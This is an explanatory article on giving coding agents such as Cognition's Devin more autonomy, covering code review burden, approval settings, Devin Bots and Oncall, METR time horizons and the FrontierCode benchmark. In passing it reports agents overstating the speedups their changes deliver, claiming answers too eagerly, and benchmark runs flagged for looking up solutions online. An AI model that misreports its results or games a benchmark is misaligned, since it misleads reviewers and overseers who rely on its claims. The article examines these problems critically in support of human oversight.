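In the wider set of 1,262 changes, a project's history with an agent predicted the outcome better than the type of change or the presence of tests did. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent built up a record in the same project. Maintainers may have learned which agents to trust or which tasks suited them. Either would be reasonable, but a good record can also lead reviewers to look less closely at the next change.

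Reviewers can approve changes that don't deliver the improvement an agent claims. Of the 30 merged changes that the researchers re-ran, 18 delivered the full improvement, three helped less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Of 23 rejected changes that the researchers managed to run, only six delivered what the agent had claimed. Reviewers may have been picking out some of the better work, but the researchers chose the two groups by different rules and tested the rejected changes less thoroughly. Speed is also unusually hard to judge by reading code, so reviewers may do better with ordinary bugs.

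### Who does the reviewing?

Even good review takes work, and the person who saves time by using an agent may not be the one who does it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had code-review experience for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October. Respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to make a limited change with a reason behind it, offer evidence beyond passing automatic checks, and have someone who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. They didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle.

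The researchers call the absence of these things "reviewability debt". The reviewer has to reconstruct an explanation if the pull request lacks one, and try the change under realistic conditions if nobody else has. Even a correct change can carry a lot of this debt, because somebody still has to confirm that it is correct.

The survey records what people say they do, and they may be less careful when they are busy. Still, their conditions suggest that an engineer who hands a ticket to Devin should read the result before asking a colleague to review it, since that engineer is most likely to know what the ticket left out. By default, Devin's pull requests include a link to the session and details of who requested the work, so a reviewer at least knows whom to ask. Administrators have been able to turn that off since November 13, 2026.

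## When does Wu think agents can be given more autonomy?

Giving Devin more autonomy can mean that engineers stop typing code, stop reading it, or stop approving it. These changes could come years apart. An engineer might type nothing but still read every line Devin writes, or might try out the finished feature without reading the code and then decide whether to merge it. Wu has given dates for when engineers will stop typing code and stop reading most of it, but he is much vaguer about approval.

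### Typing code

In March 2025, Wu compared tools such as Lovable and Bolt, which build an app from a plain-English description, to cruise control. They were useful for many tasks, but the rest still needed a person in control. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he expected fully autonomous tools to follow, though he thought complex company codebases still needed engineers who could direct the system precisely. Later that year, he expected code editors and agents to coexist for about three years. In 2026, however, he said Cognition's own engineers no longer typed code.

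The company's own figures are consistent with this. In May 2025, Devin produced about 25% of Cognition's pull requests, according to a transcripts wiki's page on Wu, and the company expected to pass 50% by the end of the year. In May 2026, Cognition said Devin had committed 89% of its engineers' code. The rest came from other tools, including Windsurf's agents, which run on an engineer's own computer, according to AI Directory.

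The 25% figure counts pull requests and the 89% figure counts committed code, so the difference between them isn't a measure of how much Devin's share grew. A commit is a saved set of changes, and one pull request can contain many. Suppose Devin opens 25 of a team's 100 pull requests, with 12 commits in each, and people open the other 75, with two commits in each. Devin then has 25% of the pull requests and two thirds of the commits. With the other numbers unchanged, Devin would need nearly 50 commits in each of its pull requests to reach 89%, so its share almost certainly grew a lot.

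Neither figure measures how much of Devin's code people reviewed. The 89% would be the same whether Cognition's engineers read all of that code or hardly any of it. They also build Devin, so they know how it behaves better than any customer does and can fix it when it causes them problems.

### Reading code

Wu told Stripe in 2025 that code would stop being the main interface in "two, three, or four years", or between 2027 and 2029. When the interviewer asked whether engineers would then look at code as rarely as they now look at assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, Wu said, "Exactly." He expected engineers to make many architectural decisions, mostly without looking at the code. He had described the same shift on Lenny's Podcast, and Lenny's Newsletter worded it as one from "bricklayers" to "architects".

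By February 2026, Wu was saying that reviewers were moving from checking the code to checking how the product behaves. Someone who watches Devin's screen recording and then tries the new button is already reviewing this way.

The comparison with assembly is weaker than it sounds. Programmers can ignore assembly because a compiler, the program that translates their code into it, follows fixed rules and very rarely makes a mistake. The code also specifies what the program should do, while a ticket in English usually leaves some of that undecided. The ticket for the refund button didn't say when the 30 days began, so Devin had to guess. A better model would guess right more often, or ask, but it would still have to fill in details that a compiler gets from the code.

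Reviewing behaviour can catch that kind of mistake if the reviewer thinks to test an order that arrived late. It is much less likely to catch a security hole or a duplicated function, because neither changes what the reviewer sees on the screen.

For some software, reading the code may never be worth the effort. Wu expects that within a few years people will routinely ask Devin for scripts they will run only once, which today would take too much of an engineer's time. If such a script sorts copies of 500 holiday photographs into folders, the owner can check the folders instead of reading the code. The code's style hardly matters because nobody will have to maintain it.

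### Approving code

In the Stripe interview, Wu gave a date by which engineers would mostly stop reading code, but no error rate or test result that an agent must reach before merging its own work. In November 2026 he told Shao that software was heading towards being "self-driving", and added that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to". A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination without approving each turn, so his remark keeps people in charge of the goal but is compatible with agents merging their own changes.

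Judging from his advice on choosing tasks and isolating agents, Wu would probably give an agent more autonomy when the task is clearly defined, a program can check the result, the agent's access is limited, and the team can undo any damage. He has not announced these conditions as a rule.

Other companies have been more explicit. Meta has a system called RADAR that merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now has an open-source version. It lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, but people still review the risky changes.

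Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes how the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo). A team can use this method to hand over approval gradually, reviewing less at first and returning to more review if incidents or reverts increase. The method will be slow to detect some faults, such as duplicated code.

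Wu usually measures success by merged pull requests, but that measure is informative only while someone might refuse to merge them. If an agent approves everything it writes, its merge rate is 100%, however bad the code. A customer who wants to drop human approval would therefore need to track something like reverts, starting while people still review the code, to have a baseline.

### What Devin Bots decide for themselves

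In March 2026, Cognition let one Devin manage others. The main Devin scopes the work, assigns the pieces, monitors progress, resolves conflicts and compiles the results, according to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026). Each managed Devin tests its changes before reporting back. A person can open any managed Devin's session to inspect the work or send a message.

Devin Bots, launched in November, extend this to open-ended work. Cognition's *Release notes* describe them as always-on Devins with their own identity, memory and permissions. A person gives a Bot a goal. The Bot breaks the work down, runs several Devin sessions at once, and keeps each going until its pull request is ready to merge. Customers can start from a template, such as a QA (quality assurance) engineer or a code reviewer.

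Shao gives the example of asking a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot assigns the work to Devins and then keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone app changes. If the iPhone app gets a new payment screen, the Bot has to work out how the Android app should change, perhaps without anyone writing a ticket. In 2025, Wu advised giving Devin tasks and keeping the problems for people. With a Bot, people can hand over something closer to a problem, and an agent does much of the scoping.

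According to Cognition, a Bot contacts people when it is blocked or needs a decision. Engineers can also tell it when to send updates or ask for a video of it testing its work. But a Bot that has misread the goal may not detect that it needs a decision. Devin's ratings of its own chances have the same weakness. The harm can be greater with a Bot, because a manager can pass a misunderstanding of the payment screen to ten Devins at once.

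Customers have to decide which changes a Bot can make without approval. Cognition's launch entry doesn't list code changes that always need a person's approval. It describes the Bot's job as getting a pull request ready to merge, so who merges it presumably depends on the customer's own rules. A company that requires an engineer to approve every pull request can apply the same rule to a Bot's pull requests.

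Cognition's approval settings for Bots also cover actions other than merging. A Bot can save automations, which are standing instructions that start work on a schedule or after an event. Each Bot has a switch for approving these automatically, but a company's administrators can require a person's approval for all Bots instead. A checkpoint is sensible here because a nightly automation, once approved, runs 365 times a year.

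Administrators can also set each outside tool that Devin uses to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". When Devin asks to use a tool, a person can grant permission for the whole session or permanently. Devin now combines similar requests, such as several for network access, into one card. This reduces interruptions, but people may read a card with six requests less carefully than a card with one.

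Wu thinks engineers need more ways to direct and inspect agents as the models improve. Someone working with an agent may need to discuss requirements, look at diagrams and try out the result. This seems right, but it is also convenient for Cognition, because Wu was answering the argument that better models will make products like his unnecessary.

Cognition said that use of Bots grew tenfold in two weeks across dozens of early customers. This figure measures demand, as does the number of Devin's daily merges.

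### Fixing live systems before anyone looks

Some customers already let Devin act before a person has reviewed anything. In October 2026, Cognition launched Devin Oncall, which investigates alerts and bug reports from live software. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call it a step towards making customers' software "self-driving".

How much Devin does without an engineer varies by company. At RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, Devin pulls the logs and sorts the reports, and engineers review its analysis. At Reducto, Devin often fixes medium-severity problems, or opens and tests a pull request, before it pages an engineer. At AngelList, it handled half of the incidents entirely on its own.

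A live system can be a reasonable place to start, even though mistakes there affect customers immediately, because delay does harm too and many first responses are easy to undo. A team can roll back to the previous version of the software or add more servers, then look for the underlying cause. Rachleff and colleagues write that until the past year, agents were too eager to claim they had found the answer, and tried large code changes when a rollback would have been enough.

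They report that Devin Oncall scored 100% on SREGym, a benchmark where an agent must find the cause of a fault in a running system and limit the damage. That is impressive, but AngelList's 50% is probably more useful to a prospective customer because it comes from real incidents. Devin didn't necessarily fail on the other half, since AngelList's engineers may have chosen to handle some of those incidents themselves. The customer stories come from Cognition, which naturally picks good ones.

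### Does fast progress justify less oversight?

Wu expects these changes soon because coding agents have improved quickly. In his June 2025 conference talk, he argued that the amount of work AI could do was doubling every seven months, and in coding every 70 days. He forecast a 16- to 64-fold increase in a year.

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference over a year. Doubling every seven months gives about 1.7 doublings a year, or 3.3 times as much work, while doubling every 70 days gives 5.2, or about 37 times as much. Wu's range works out to four to six doublings a year.

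The seven-month figure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it, and calls this the model's time horizon. Because the time horizon measures how long the person takes, a Bot that runs for two weeks doesn't necessarily have a two-week time horizon.

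Wu's forecast has held up fairly well on this measure. METR's estimate for OpenAI's o3, released two months before his talk, was about 90 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. That is nearly ten times as long in under ten months, a rate of about 17-fold a year, which is near the bottom of Wu's range. But the Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain. METR's interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, so the increase over o3 could be anywhere from 4-fold to 65-fold. METR had also changed its set of tasks between the two estimates.

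Even if Wu is right about the growth, a longer time horizon doesn't mean that people can stop checking. A team that hands over 20 tasks at the limit of a model's time horizon should expect about ten to fail. If the time horizon then grows 16-fold, the team can hand over tasks 16 times as long, but about half of those will still fail. The team gains reliability only if it keeps giving the model shorter tasks. To merge code without approval, it would need to know the task length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time, or more if mistakes are serious, and that length is much shorter than the 50% time horizon.

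### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR has also found that models with high scores on popular coding benchmarks often write changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. In June 2026, Cognition launched FrontierCode, a benchmark built to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a model's changes. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

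The maintainers decided what they would require before merging. Some criteria cover "blockers", faults that would stop a merge, such as a wrong result, a broken existing feature or a change that touches too much of the code. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Other solutions get a score that also reflects lesser matters such as style and readability. The benchmark also runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, because tests that pass there can't be testing the fix.

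FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, so they partly test what Wu considers hardest for agents, which is working out what a person wants from a short request.

In one task, every warning was supposed to go through a single new function, which would print it to the error output. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there and the others would still appear on the screen. Under the maintainer's criteria, this flaw was serious enough to block the change. A reviewer who only tried out the program would have approved it, which is a good reason to be careful about reviewing a program's behaviour instead of its code.

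Opus 4.8 scored highest on Diamond, Cognition's set of the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. These are average scores rather than pass rates. A passing solution can lose points for style, so Opus 4.8 may have passed somewhat more than 13.4% of the time. Because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the scores are also a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed with a routine ticket.

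Still, it is striking that a company that sells autonomous agents published this result. The result also suits Wu's argument that models need a good product around them. Cognition sensibly keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the criteria are fair.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the June results, and the benchmark has changed too. Version 1.1 gives a zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. It reports results for the 100 hardest tasks and for all 150. Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately. A higher score on either version therefore doesn't show an improvement on the 13.4%. Measuring progress would require running the old and new models on the same version and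 the same tasks.
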